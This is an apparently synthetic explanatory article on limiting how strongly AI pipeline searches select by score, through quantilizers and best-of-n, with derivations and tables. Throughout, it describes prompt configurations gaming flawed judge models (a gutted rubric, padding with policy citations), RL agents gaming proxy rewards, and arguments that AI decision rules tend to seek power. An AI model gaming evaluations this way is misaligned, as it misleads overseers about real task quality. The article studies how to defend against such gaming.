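# Quantilized and Soft Selection Among Candidate AI Pipeline Configurations

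## How AI pipelines are searched, and why the top score can mislead

An AI pipeline is a program that performs a task by calling one or more language models, often with tools and ordinary code between the calls. Its performance depends on the models and everything around them, including the wording of the prompts, the worked examples in them, the available tools and the control code that decides which call comes next. A configuration is one complete setting of all these parts. Engineers can tune configurations by hand, but many now use an outer search, which proposes configurations, scores each on test cases and selects one for use. The search is called "outer" because it is separate from the work the pipeline does on each input. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) lists instructions, agent memories, tools and whole programs among the things that such searches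 rewrite.

The score is an imperfect measure of what the engineer wants. A search that always keeps the top scorer will sometimes keep a configuration that scored well by luck or because of a flaw in the test. Better tests help with both problems. Another remedy is to limit how much the score influences which configuration goes into service. Quantilization, softmax selection and best-of-n with a small n all do this, and each has mathematical results on how far it can shift the odds of choosing a given configuration.

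### One search, step by step

DSPy, an open-source Python framework for building pipelines, has more than 7.5 million downloads a month. Its *Tutorial* describes a typical pipeline that reads messages to a facilities company and labels each with an urgency, a sentiment and any of ten service categories. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, does the labelling with three prompts, one for each type of label. Each prompt starts as a single line, such as an instruction to read the message and determine its urgency. A working support desk would probably add a few solved examples to each prompt and use a second call to review the labels. The configuration would then also include the examples and the reviewer's prompt.

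The search begins when GPT-5, a stronger model, reads the small model's attempts at three messages along with the correct labels and writes a new prompt. Its first rewrite turned the one-line urgency instruction into a long guide covering safety hazards, deadlines and tone. The metric then scores each message as the average of three accuracies, one per label. The old and new prompts both scored 75.6% on the same three messages, so the search discarded the new one.

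After 39 such rounds the search had kept 22 configurations, including the original. It selected the one with the highest average on 66 validation messages, 86.3% against 72.1% for the original. On 68 further messages not used in the search, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 87.0%, so the improvement over the original is real. The evidence for choosing that particular configuration is much weaker, because three others also scored 86% to the nearest point. One urgency label on one message changes the average by half a point, so the winner's lead over each of them amounted to fewer than two such labels.

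### How GEPA and MIPROv2 choose

The tutorial used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA* as a way to improve prompts without retraining any model. GEPA divides the available examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and starts with a pool that holds only the original configuration. In each round, it picks a parent from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback examples. A language model then rewrites the prompt of one module, using the parent's prompt, a record of what the pipeline did, the scores and any written comments from the evaluator, such as compiler errors. If the new configuration beats its parent on that batch, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. An optional merge step combines prompts from two successful lines of descent.

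GEPA chooses the configuration to rewrite at random from those that have the highest score so far on at least one validation example. It excludes any configuration that another dominates, and weights the draw by the number of examples on which each remaining configuration leads. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with a greedy search that always rewrites the current best configuration. Over four tasks, with the small open model Qwen3 8B, the random draw raised the average score by 12.4 points and the greedy search raised it by 6.1. The greedy search tended to use its budget refining one early idea.

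This tolerance applies only during the search. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that GEPA uses the set of per-example leaders only for exploration and returns the configuration with the highest aggregate validation score.

MIPROv2, by contrast, prepares candidate instructions and examples before it searches over combinations of them. It descends from MIPRO, which tunes instructions and worked examples together (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024, *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*). According to DSPy, MIPROv2 first runs training inputs through the pipeline and keeps the successful runs as candidate examples. A language model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, some of the examples and a random tip, such as to be concise. Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of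 which choices go with high scores, picks each combination to try, and MIPROv2 scores it on a batch of 35 validation examples by default. At regular intervals it takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. It returns the combination that scored highest on the full set.

MIPROv2 and GEPA both end in hard selection, but they get their candidates differently. MIPROv2 fixes its pool of instructions and examples before it starts comparing combinations. GEPA uses the scores to choose which parents the language model sees, so the kind of configuration the model is likely to write shifts as the search goes on.

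### Measuring how far selection shifts the odds

The proposer generates the candidates, and in the tutorial it is GPT-5. If an engineer ran it many times without selecting by score, some configurations would turn up often and others almost never, and these probabilities make up the base distribution. The proxy score is the measurement used to rank the candidates, here the average accuracy on 66 messages. It only approximates true quality, which is what the engineer wants from the pipeline. For example, the tutorial's metric deducts as much for a misread sentiment as for a gas leak marked low urgency, but most facilities managers would consider the second mistake worse.

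A selection rule takes scored candidates and picks one. The proposer's output is random, and the rule may also draw at random, so selection produces a second distribution, which gives the probability that each configuration ends up in use. The base probability of configuration c is p(c), and its probability after selection is s(c). Two numbers describe how much s differs from p.

KL divergence is the average log ratio between them, taken under the selected distribution:

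KL(s‖p) = Σ s(c) · ln[s(c) / p(c)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the value is zero when selection changes nothing. The probability cap is the largest factor by which the rule can multiply the base probability of any set of candidates. For a finite list of candidates, this equals the largest ratio s(c)/p(c), because the ratio for a set is a weighted average of its members' ratios.

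Suppose a proposer can write only two configurations. With probability 0.9 it writes an honest one, and with probability 0.1 it writes an exploit, which scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator and not because it does the task well. A mild selection rule raises the exploit's probability to 0.4 and lowers the honest configuration's to 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats, and the cap is 0.4/0.1 = 4. The second row below shows a rule that always selects the exploit. The third row changes the base probabilities so that the exploit starts out very rare.

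| Exploit's base probability | Its probability after selection | KL divergence (nats) | Probability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50 |

The third row has the smallest divergence and by far the largest cap. This can happen because KL divergence is an average, so a rare configuration can become fifty times more likely without changing the average much. A cap limits that increase directly. If exploits have total base probability ε and the cap is k, their probability after selection is at most kε. A cap of k also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln k, since no term in the average can exceed ln k, but a small divergence does not by itself guarantee a cap.

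### Two ways a high score misleads

Agrawal and colleagues state the goal of the search as maximizing a metric's expected value over all the tasks the pipeline might be given. An actual search falls short of this goal because it scores pipelines on a finite sample of tasks, which adds random error to the scores. The goal can also be wrong, because the metric may reward something other than what the engineer wants. This mismatch adds systematic error.

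One reason the top score can mislead is random error. If twenty configurations of a ticket classifier each have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and each is scored on 50 tickets, chance alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 90% on average, ten points above its true accuracy. This upward bias in the score of a candidate chosen for its high score is called the winner's curse. With 5,000 tickets, it falls to about one point. In practice, every candidate is scored on the same tickets, so their errors partly coincide and the bias is smaller.

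Hu and Tang give a formula for estimating how much of a winner's measured lead is real. Let v be the variance of true quality among the candidates in a batch, and e the variance of the measurement noise specific to each candidate. Assuming normal distributions and a fresh set of test items, the winner's expected true lead over the batch average is its measured lead times v/(v + e). If the standard deviation is 2 points for true accuracy and 4 points for noise, then v is 4 and e is 16. The fraction is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, so a measured lead of 10 points gives an expected true lead of 2 points.

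The fraction is the same for every candidate in the batch, so the top scorer is still the best choice among them. Random error of this kind inflates the reported number and can make a change look worthwhile when the old configuration was better. Using more test items would reduce the problem, as would a final check on items that the search never used, but drawing at random from the runners-up would not. With only 16 validation items, Hu and Tang found overstated gains of up to 26 points in GEPA and 7 in MIPROv2. In DSPy, GEPA logs a warning about overfitting when the user supplies no separate validation set.

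A larger test set does not remove systematic error. Suppose the ticket classifier must also explain its labels, and a judge model (a language model used as a grader) rates the explanations. The judge gives full marks to any explanation that cites a section of company policy. One candidate prompt tells the classifier to end every explanation with such a citation, relevant or not. This raises its score from 82 to 95, but the classifier misroutes as many tickets as before. Scoring the prompt on 5,000 tickets would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

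Real searches do find candidates that score better without doing the task better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge model's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One candidate replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 everywhere. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites another production case, in which a rewritten prompt adopted the vocabulary that a judge favoured. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

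If an evaluator scores every configuration five points too high, the ranking is still correct, as Wahi points out about constant errors in general. Errors that favour some candidates over others can harm the selection, depending on how often the proposer writes the favoured kind and how strongly the selection rule favours high scores. Limits on selection are aimed mainly at this problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, classes both errors as forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once someone optimizes for it. According to the essay, the statistical form appears even under weak optimization, while the adversarial form, in which something in the search space actively games the measure, tends to appear only under strong optimization. This ordering is rough, and bugs do not follow it. The gutted rubric,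 for example, appeared in an early prototype.

### Selecting an answer and selecting a configuration

Most of the theory of limited selection is about choosing among answers. For each question, a language model writes several replies, a scorer ranks them, and a rule picks the one the user sees. An outer search instead picks one configuration, which then handles every input until someone replaces it. Wahi writes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of answers, whereas a misleading explanation may spoil only one.

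Suppose a selection rule has a 4% chance of choosing an exploit, and 1,000 tickets arrive. If the rule picks a separate answer for each ticket, about 40 answers will be bad, and a modest spot check will probably find some of them. If it picks one configuration for all the tickets, there is a 96% chance that none are affected and a 4% chance that all of them are. The expected number of bad answers is 40 in both cases, so a guarantee about averages does not distinguish between them, though the difference may matter to an operator with a single pipeline.

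Sampling another answer takes one more call to the model, so a researcher can easily draw thousands, but testing another configuration takes a run over many test cases. The tutorial's search had a budget of about 1,643 scored runs of the pipeline and ended with 22 configurations. A configuration's score is also an average over a sample of tasks, so it has sampling noise that a fixed scorer's rating of a single answer does not. The mathematics still applies to whole configurations as long as there is a base distribution to draw from and a score to rank them by.

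A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of candidates by proxy score, in proportion to the base distribution. Best-of-n draws n candidates independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Softmax selection picks each candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature, so at a low temperature it almost always picks the top scorer.

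## Quantilization: choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* dates Taylor's first post to September of that year, and a workshop paper followed in 2016. Taylor was writing about agents that choose actions. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the workshop paper, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposed drawing an action at random from the best few percent of some distribution, such as the actions a human might take, instead of always taking the top-scoring action. The same mathematics applies to pipelines if configurations replace actions and the proposer supplies the distribution.

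### The definition, including ties

A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of configurations in proportion to the base distribution p, where q is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The exact definition also has to deal with ties. For a configuration c, let H be the total base probability of all configurations that score strictly higher than c. Let T be the total base probability of those that score exactly the same, including c itself. The probability of selecting c is

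- p(c)/q, if H + T ≤ q
- 0, if H ≥ q
- (p(c)/T) × (q − H)/q, in the remaining case

The third line applies when a group of tied configurations straddles the threshold. Only part of the group fits in the top fraction, so its members share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Such ties are common with small test sets, which allow only a few distinct scores. At q = 1 the rule reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it always picks the top scorer.

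The table applies the definition to the ticket classifier, with invented numbers. The exploit is the policy-citation prompt from the earlier example.

| Configuration | Base probability | Proxy score | Selected at q = 0.1 | Selected at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy citation in every explanation (exploit) | 0.01 | 95 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Detailed instructions with solved examples | 0.04 | 88 | 0.40 | 0 |
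| Detailed instructions only | 0.10 | 86 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Short instructions with a reviewing call | 0.05 | 86 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.80 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the top two configurations take up half of the top fraction, and the two tied at 86 split the other half in a 2:1 ratio. At q = 0.01, the exploit fills the whole fraction, so the quantilizer always picks it, as hard selection would.

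### Why no candidate gains more than a factor of 1/q

The probability cap of a q-quantilizer is 1/q. The selected probability is exactly p(c)/q in the first line of the definition and zero in the second. In the third line, H + T is greater than q, so q − H is less than T and the selected probability is less than p(c)/q.

A limit on expected cost follows directly. Let cost(c) be any harm that configuration c does and the proxy score misses, on a scale where zero means no harm. Then

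Σ s(c) · cost(c) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(c) · cost(c)

because s(c) is never more than p(c)/q and no cost is negative. The expected cost after selection is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the proposer's output without any selection. MIRI gives the same two cases as the table: a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as the base distribution on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

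Suppose an exploit costs a company $20,000 in misrouted tickets and other drafts cost nothing. If 1% of the proposer's drafts are exploits, an unselected draft costs $200 on average. The bound on the expected cost is then $2,000 at q = 0.1 and $20,000 at q = 0.01. The second bound offers no protection, because choosing an exploit for certain would also cost $20,000. If only one draft in 10,000 is an exploit, the average cost of an unselected draft is $2 and the bounds are $20 and $200. Whether a given q is safe therefore depends on how often the proposer drafts exploits.

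The engineer does not need to know which configurations are harmful or why they score well. But the bound covers only a single selection, and the factor can compound over a series of them.

### The best rule when the cost is unknown

Taylor also proved that no other selection rule with the same cap achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. The theorem assumes the designer knows only that cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most some number b. The designer therefore knows that the proposer's raw output is tolerable on average, but not which outputs are harmful.

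The proof starts from the requirement that selection never raise the expected cost by more than a factor of 1/q, whatever the cost function is. No configuration c can then be selected with probability above p(c)/q, because a cost function that is positive only for c would violate the requirement. To get the highest expected score under these limits, the designer gives the top scorer as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a q-quantilizer.

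Suppose an adversary knows the selection rule, but not the outcome of its random draw, and decides which configurations are harmful while keeping the average base cost at or below b. A configuration with base probability p(c) can carry a cost of up to b/p(c), so a rare configuration can be very harmful. The adversary does best by putting the entire cost on the configuration whose probability the rule has multiplied most, which makes the expected loss b times the cap. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every configuration above the threshold by the same factor, so none of them is a better target than another.

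If cost is the number of points by which the proxy score overstates true quality, the expected true quality of a q-quantilizer is at least its expected proxy score minus b/q. With b at half a point, the configurations in the earlier table give these guarantees:

| Rule | Expected proxy score | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 77.4 | 0.5 | 76.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 86.9 | 2.5 | 84.4 |
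| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 87.7 | 5 | 82.7 |
| Always the configuration that scores 88 | 88 | 12.5 | 75.5 |
| Always the top scorer | 95 | 50 | 45 |

The best guarantee here comes at q = 0.2. An engineer rarely knows b, which makes q hard to set in practice.

Always choosing the configuration that scores 88 avoids the suspicious 95 but gives a worse guarantee than no selection at all. The gap would be far larger with real prompts, because a proposer is so unlikely to write one exact 500-word prompt that the prompt could be enormously harmful with almost no effect on the average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same problem affects rules that pick the single option with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to past examples. Penalizing strange configurations may well be sensible, but it does not give quantilization's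 guarantee if the rule always picks the same configuration.

### Quantilizing a finite batch

A language model can write too many configurations to list and score them all. A practical quantilizer instead draws N configurations from the base distribution, scores them, and picks one uniformly at random from the top m. This makes any configuration at most N/m times as likely to be picked as in a single draw from the base distribution.

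To see why, take any set B of configurations, such as all the exploits. The rule returns any given draw with probability at most 1/m, whatever the other draws are. The probability that a given draw is in B and is returned is therefore at most p(B)/m. Summing over the N draws, we get a probability of at most N·p(B)/m that the rule returns a configuration in B.

Picking at random from the best five of 50 drafts gives a cap of 10, the same as a 0.1-quantilizer. If 1% of drafts are exploits and exploits always score highest, this rule returns an exploit at most 10% of the time. Keeping the best of the 50 would return an exploit whenever the batch contained one, which happens about 39% of the time.

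The finite rule only approximates a quantilizer, because an unlucky batch may contain few configurations from the true top tenth, and the pick may then be mediocre. The cap is still exact, and because its proof doesn't use the scores, a noisy test set can lower the quality of the pick without raising the cap. The proof does require that each draw, taken by itself, follows the base distribution. GEPA's later drafts don't meet this condition, because its proposals shift as the search goes on.

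Removing duplicate drafts before selection can raise the cap. Suppose a proposer writes 100 drafts, only 30 of them distinct, and the software deletes the copies before taking the top tenth. It then picks from three configurations, so the cap is 100/3, or about 33, rather than 10.

A small q is also expensive, because the cap can only reach 100 if N is at least 100, and all N configurations have to be scored. The budget in the DSPy tutorial would cover 24 full passes over its validation messages. With that budget, a quantilizer could score 24 drafts and pick one of the top two at random, for a cap of 12. LessWrong's index page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That may be right for agents acting in the world, but quantilizing over a batch of prompts only requires sorting them by score and picking one at random from the top fraction.

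### When the score misses benefits as well as harms

Taylor's theorem assumes that the proxy score leaves out only harm. Carey drops that assumption and models true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can see, and a hidden reward, which it cannot. The system also has demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution and have an average hidden reward of at least −b. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on the limits of the hidden reward.

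| Limits on hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Never above h, possibly very negative | Quantilizer | Expected explicit reward − b/q − h(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −d, possibly very high | Pure optimization or pure imitation | Highest explicit reward − d, or average explicit reward of the demonstrations − b |
| No limit either way | Pure imitation | Average explicit reward of the demonstrations − b |

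Setting h to zero in the top row gives Taylor's result. At q = 0.1, each point of possible hidden benefit takes nine points off the guarantee, because large benefits can offset large harms in the average. Suppose half of a proposer's prompts have the hidden effect of calming angry customers, and the other half have the hidden effect of annoying them. The average hidden effect is zero, but selecting by score might keep mostly the prompts that annoy customers. According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

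The middle row matters for modest pipelines. If the engineer knows that no hidden flaw can subtract more than 5 points, always taking the top scorer in the ticket example guarantees 95 − 5 = 90, which beats every quantilizer in the earlier table. Quantilization is worth using when the worst failures, such as leaking customer records, are much worse than the score can reflect, and when unmeasured benefits are small.

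### Experiments in games and a gridworld

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that invites gaming:

- **Mountain Car.** A car must get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 games played by hand.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot must stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. Carey and a volunteer supplied 3,835 attempts.
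- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the ordinary game score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores points indefinitely. The 380 recorded games came from a public dataset.

For each game, Carey trained an imitator on all the recorded play and quantilizers on the top fraction q by proxy reward, for several values of q. Carey also trained a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, to maximize the proxy alone. In all three games this agent earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

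The quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three games, but did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory suggested the opposite pattern, because its guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where hidden reward had an upper limit. Carey's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more positive than the detailed results.

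These games test learning as well as the selection rule. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about 38 recorded attempts from which to learn to move, so a poor result could come from too little training data. Picking a finished prompt from a batch requires no such learning. The results provide little evidence about the cap itself, which is a theorem, but they show that a smaller q does not reliably improve true performance.

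In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a related case in which an agent moves between states and some states report a false reward. Their quantilizer chooses uniformly among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than among a fixed fraction of candidates. Rewards run from 0 to 1. They assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, with at least 10% of states worth 0.9 or more, at least 20% worth 0.8 or more, and so on.

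Suppose at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 3.2% of states pass it. At most one in 32 of these can be corrupt, so the agent picks an uncorrupted state worth at least 0.968 with a probability of about 0.968. Its expected true reward is at least 0.94, within about 0.06 of the maximum. An agent that maximizes observed reward can miss nearly all of the true reward under the same conditions.

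Everitt and colleagues add that randomizing the choice would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Randomizing helps because a maximizer tends to select the states where the reward is wrong. So it is fair to assume an adversary, as Taylor's theorem does. A search for high scores finds the flaws in a judge model much as if someone had planted them.

They also ran a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax variant chooses higher-valued actions more often without always choosing the best one.

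| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers earned far more true reward once there were several good tiles to choose from. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. An operator who selects one configuration and keeps it faces the same kind of variation.

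Everitt and colleagues found another problem when they extended the method to whole policies, meaning complete plans of behaviour. Many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, so sampling among them only changes how the agent gets there. Prompts have this problem too. A proposer that has found the policy-citation trick can word it in many ways, and if those wordings fill the top tenth of the batch, a random pick from it will return the trick. The cap still holds, but it applies to the combined base probability of all the wordings, which may be large.

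### The bounded-bits objection

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a limit on how much information its choice can contain. On any goal, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies that take log₂(1/q) bits to describe, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilization has the same weakness.

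The equivalence can be argued in both directions. In a long pseudo-random list of strategies sampled fairly from the base distribution, at least one of the first few times 1/q entries will almost certainly be in the top fraction q. Specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a constant. An optimizer with that many bits can specify this strategy or a better one, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer. In the other direction, suppose strategies are computer programs and the base distribution favours short ones. The best program of n bits then has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q set to that probability scores at least as well as the program.

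However, this equivalence in scores does not guarantee equal protection against harm, which is the reason to use a quantilizer. An optimizer choosing from a fixed list always picks the same entry, which gives the adversary a single target. If the list is a fresh random sample of 1/q drafts, the optimizer keeps the best of the batch, and the top-m argument with m = 1 gives it a cap of 1/q. In that case, the small number of bits provides the protection.

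The equivalence also ignores additive constants, which matter at the scale of a prompt search. Ten extra bits would multiply the cap by about a thousand, far more than the factor of ten from a 0.1-quantilizer's 3.3 bits. The objection is stronger for a very capable agent with a tiny q. At q = one in a billion, the cap places no limit on a catastrophic strategy whose base probability is one in a billion or higher.

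MIRI discusses a related worry that an agent that settles for a good enough action might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A similar case in pipelines is a configuration whose control code generates 100 answers to each ticket and keeps the one the judge model scores highest. A quantilizer might well select this configuration. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if the base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. This condition applies to the proposer, not the selection rule.

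### Whether quantilizers still seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) presents a more general challenge. It examines which choices a decision rule makes across many possible goals. In its simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, Pac-Man can go one way and be killed by a ghost, or go the other way, survive, and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. Staying alive is best under most goals because it leaves more outcomes open, which is what Turner and Tadepalli mean by seeking power.

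This result depends on retargetability. A rule is retargetable if swapping the values of outcomes can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if one set contains k copies of another, then among the rearrangements of any goal, at least k times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This holds for perfect maximizers, rules that deliberately minimize value, softmax selection, best-of-n with uniform draws and quantilizers, so softening the selection does not by itself remove the tendency to favour the larger set.

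For quantilizers, however, Turner and Tadepalli's proof assumes a uniform base distribution over the available options, so Pac-Man survives two times in three before any selection takes place. Taylor proposed using a base distribution in which dangerous behaviour is rare. The 1/q cap then holds for every goal, including those that reward power most. The two results are compatible because Turner and Tadepalli count the goals that favour an outcome, while the cap limits how likely that outcome can become under any one goal.

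How well a quantilizer protects a pipeline depends on how often the proposer writes configurations with more access than the task needs. Suppose one draft in 1,000 gives the ticket classifier permission to edit customer records. A 0.1-quantilizer selects such a configuration at most 1% of the time, however highly it scores on the metric. If half of all drafts include that permission, the quantilizer could select one every time. The engineer would then have to remove the permission from the drafts before selection, or from the system that runs them.

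## Best-of-n selection and its KL-divergence bound

Best-of-n draws n independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. It is simple to run and widely used, and its only setting is n. At n = 1 it returns a draft without any selection, and as n grows it approaches hard selection over everything the proposer can write.

A larger n is not always better. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, tested this on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems. They collected 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems and used a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, to choose among them. The chosen answer's reward score kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. An engineer choosing n therefore needs to know how quickly best-of-n selection moves away from the base distribution as n grows. The usual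 measure is its KL divergence from that distribution, given by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation replaces each configuration's score with its percentile u, the probability that a random draft from the proposer scores lower. A configuration with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the proposer's drafts. This doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n selects the same configuration. If there are no ties and each configuration is very unlikely, the percentile of a random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1.

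The best of n sampled configurations falls below percentile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a configuration at percentile u. With n = 10, the factor is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. Selection makes configurations below about the 77th percentile less likely.

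KL divergence is the average log of this factor under the selected distribution:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

= ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

= ln n − (n − 1)/n

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the integral in the second line.

The table shows the result for four values of n, with the probability cap and the highest possible win rate. The win rate is the chance that the selected configuration outscores a fresh, unselected draft, counting a tie as half a win.

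| n | KL divergence from the formula (nats) | Probability cap | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The n drafts and the fresh one are n + 1 draws from the same source, so without ties the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the win rate. Going from 10 drafts to 100 therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the win rate and multiplies the cap by ten. These are wins on the proxy score, so an exploit that always scores highest would win nearly every comparison.

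### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues list six papers from 2020 to 2024 that quoted the formula as the exact divergence, and they disproved the equality with an example that has two equally likely outputs. Suppose, for instance, that a proposer can write only two prompts, each with probability one half, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse prompt only if all n drafts are copies of it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 10 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, because selection can at most double the better prompt's probability, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

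The error comes from treating every point on the percentile scale as a separate configuration. A configuration with base probability p(c) fills an interval of width p(c), and selection cannot favour one end of the interval over the other. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n returns the configuration with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. By the data processing inequality, merging points into intervals can lower the KL divergence between the two distributions but never raise it.

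Tied configurations share one interval and split its probability in proportion to their base probabilities. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to reproduce the output of best-of-n, derives the exact probabilities, including those for ties. The table shows these probabilities for the ticket classifier from the discussion of quantilizers.

| Configuration | Base probability | Proxy score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
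|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy citation in every explanation (exploit) | 0.01 | 95 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Detailed instructions with solved examples | 0.04 | 88 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Detailed instructions only | 0.10 | 86 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Short instructions with a reviewing call | 0.05 | 86 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Everything else | 0.80 | 75 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The true divergence is 1.20 nats for the best of 10 and 3.40 for the best of 100, while the formula gives 1.40 and 3.62.

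### Repeated and near-duplicate drafts

How far the formula overshoots depends on how often the proposer produces identical drafts. Beirami and colleagues proved that the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent drafts are identical, which is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. If two drafts match one time in 10,000, the formula is at most 0.018 nats too high at n = 10. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the base probability of the most likely configuration is far below 1. Long prompts usually meet this condition, because a language model rarely writes the same 500 words twice.

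If the proposer repeats itself, the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. If it can write only L configurations, all equally likely, the divergence levels off near ln L once n reaches about L, since further drafts are mostly copies. Beirami and colleagues saw something similar with Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google. The formula was already loose at n of about 20 for a question that leaves little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?"

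A divergence that has levelled off can start rising again. In another of their examples, the best of five possible outputs has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four split the rest equally. The divergence stays near ln 4, or 1.4 nats, while n is in the hundreds. As n approaches and passes 10,000, the rare output, which in a prompt search could be an exploit, appears more often, and the divergence climbs towards ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

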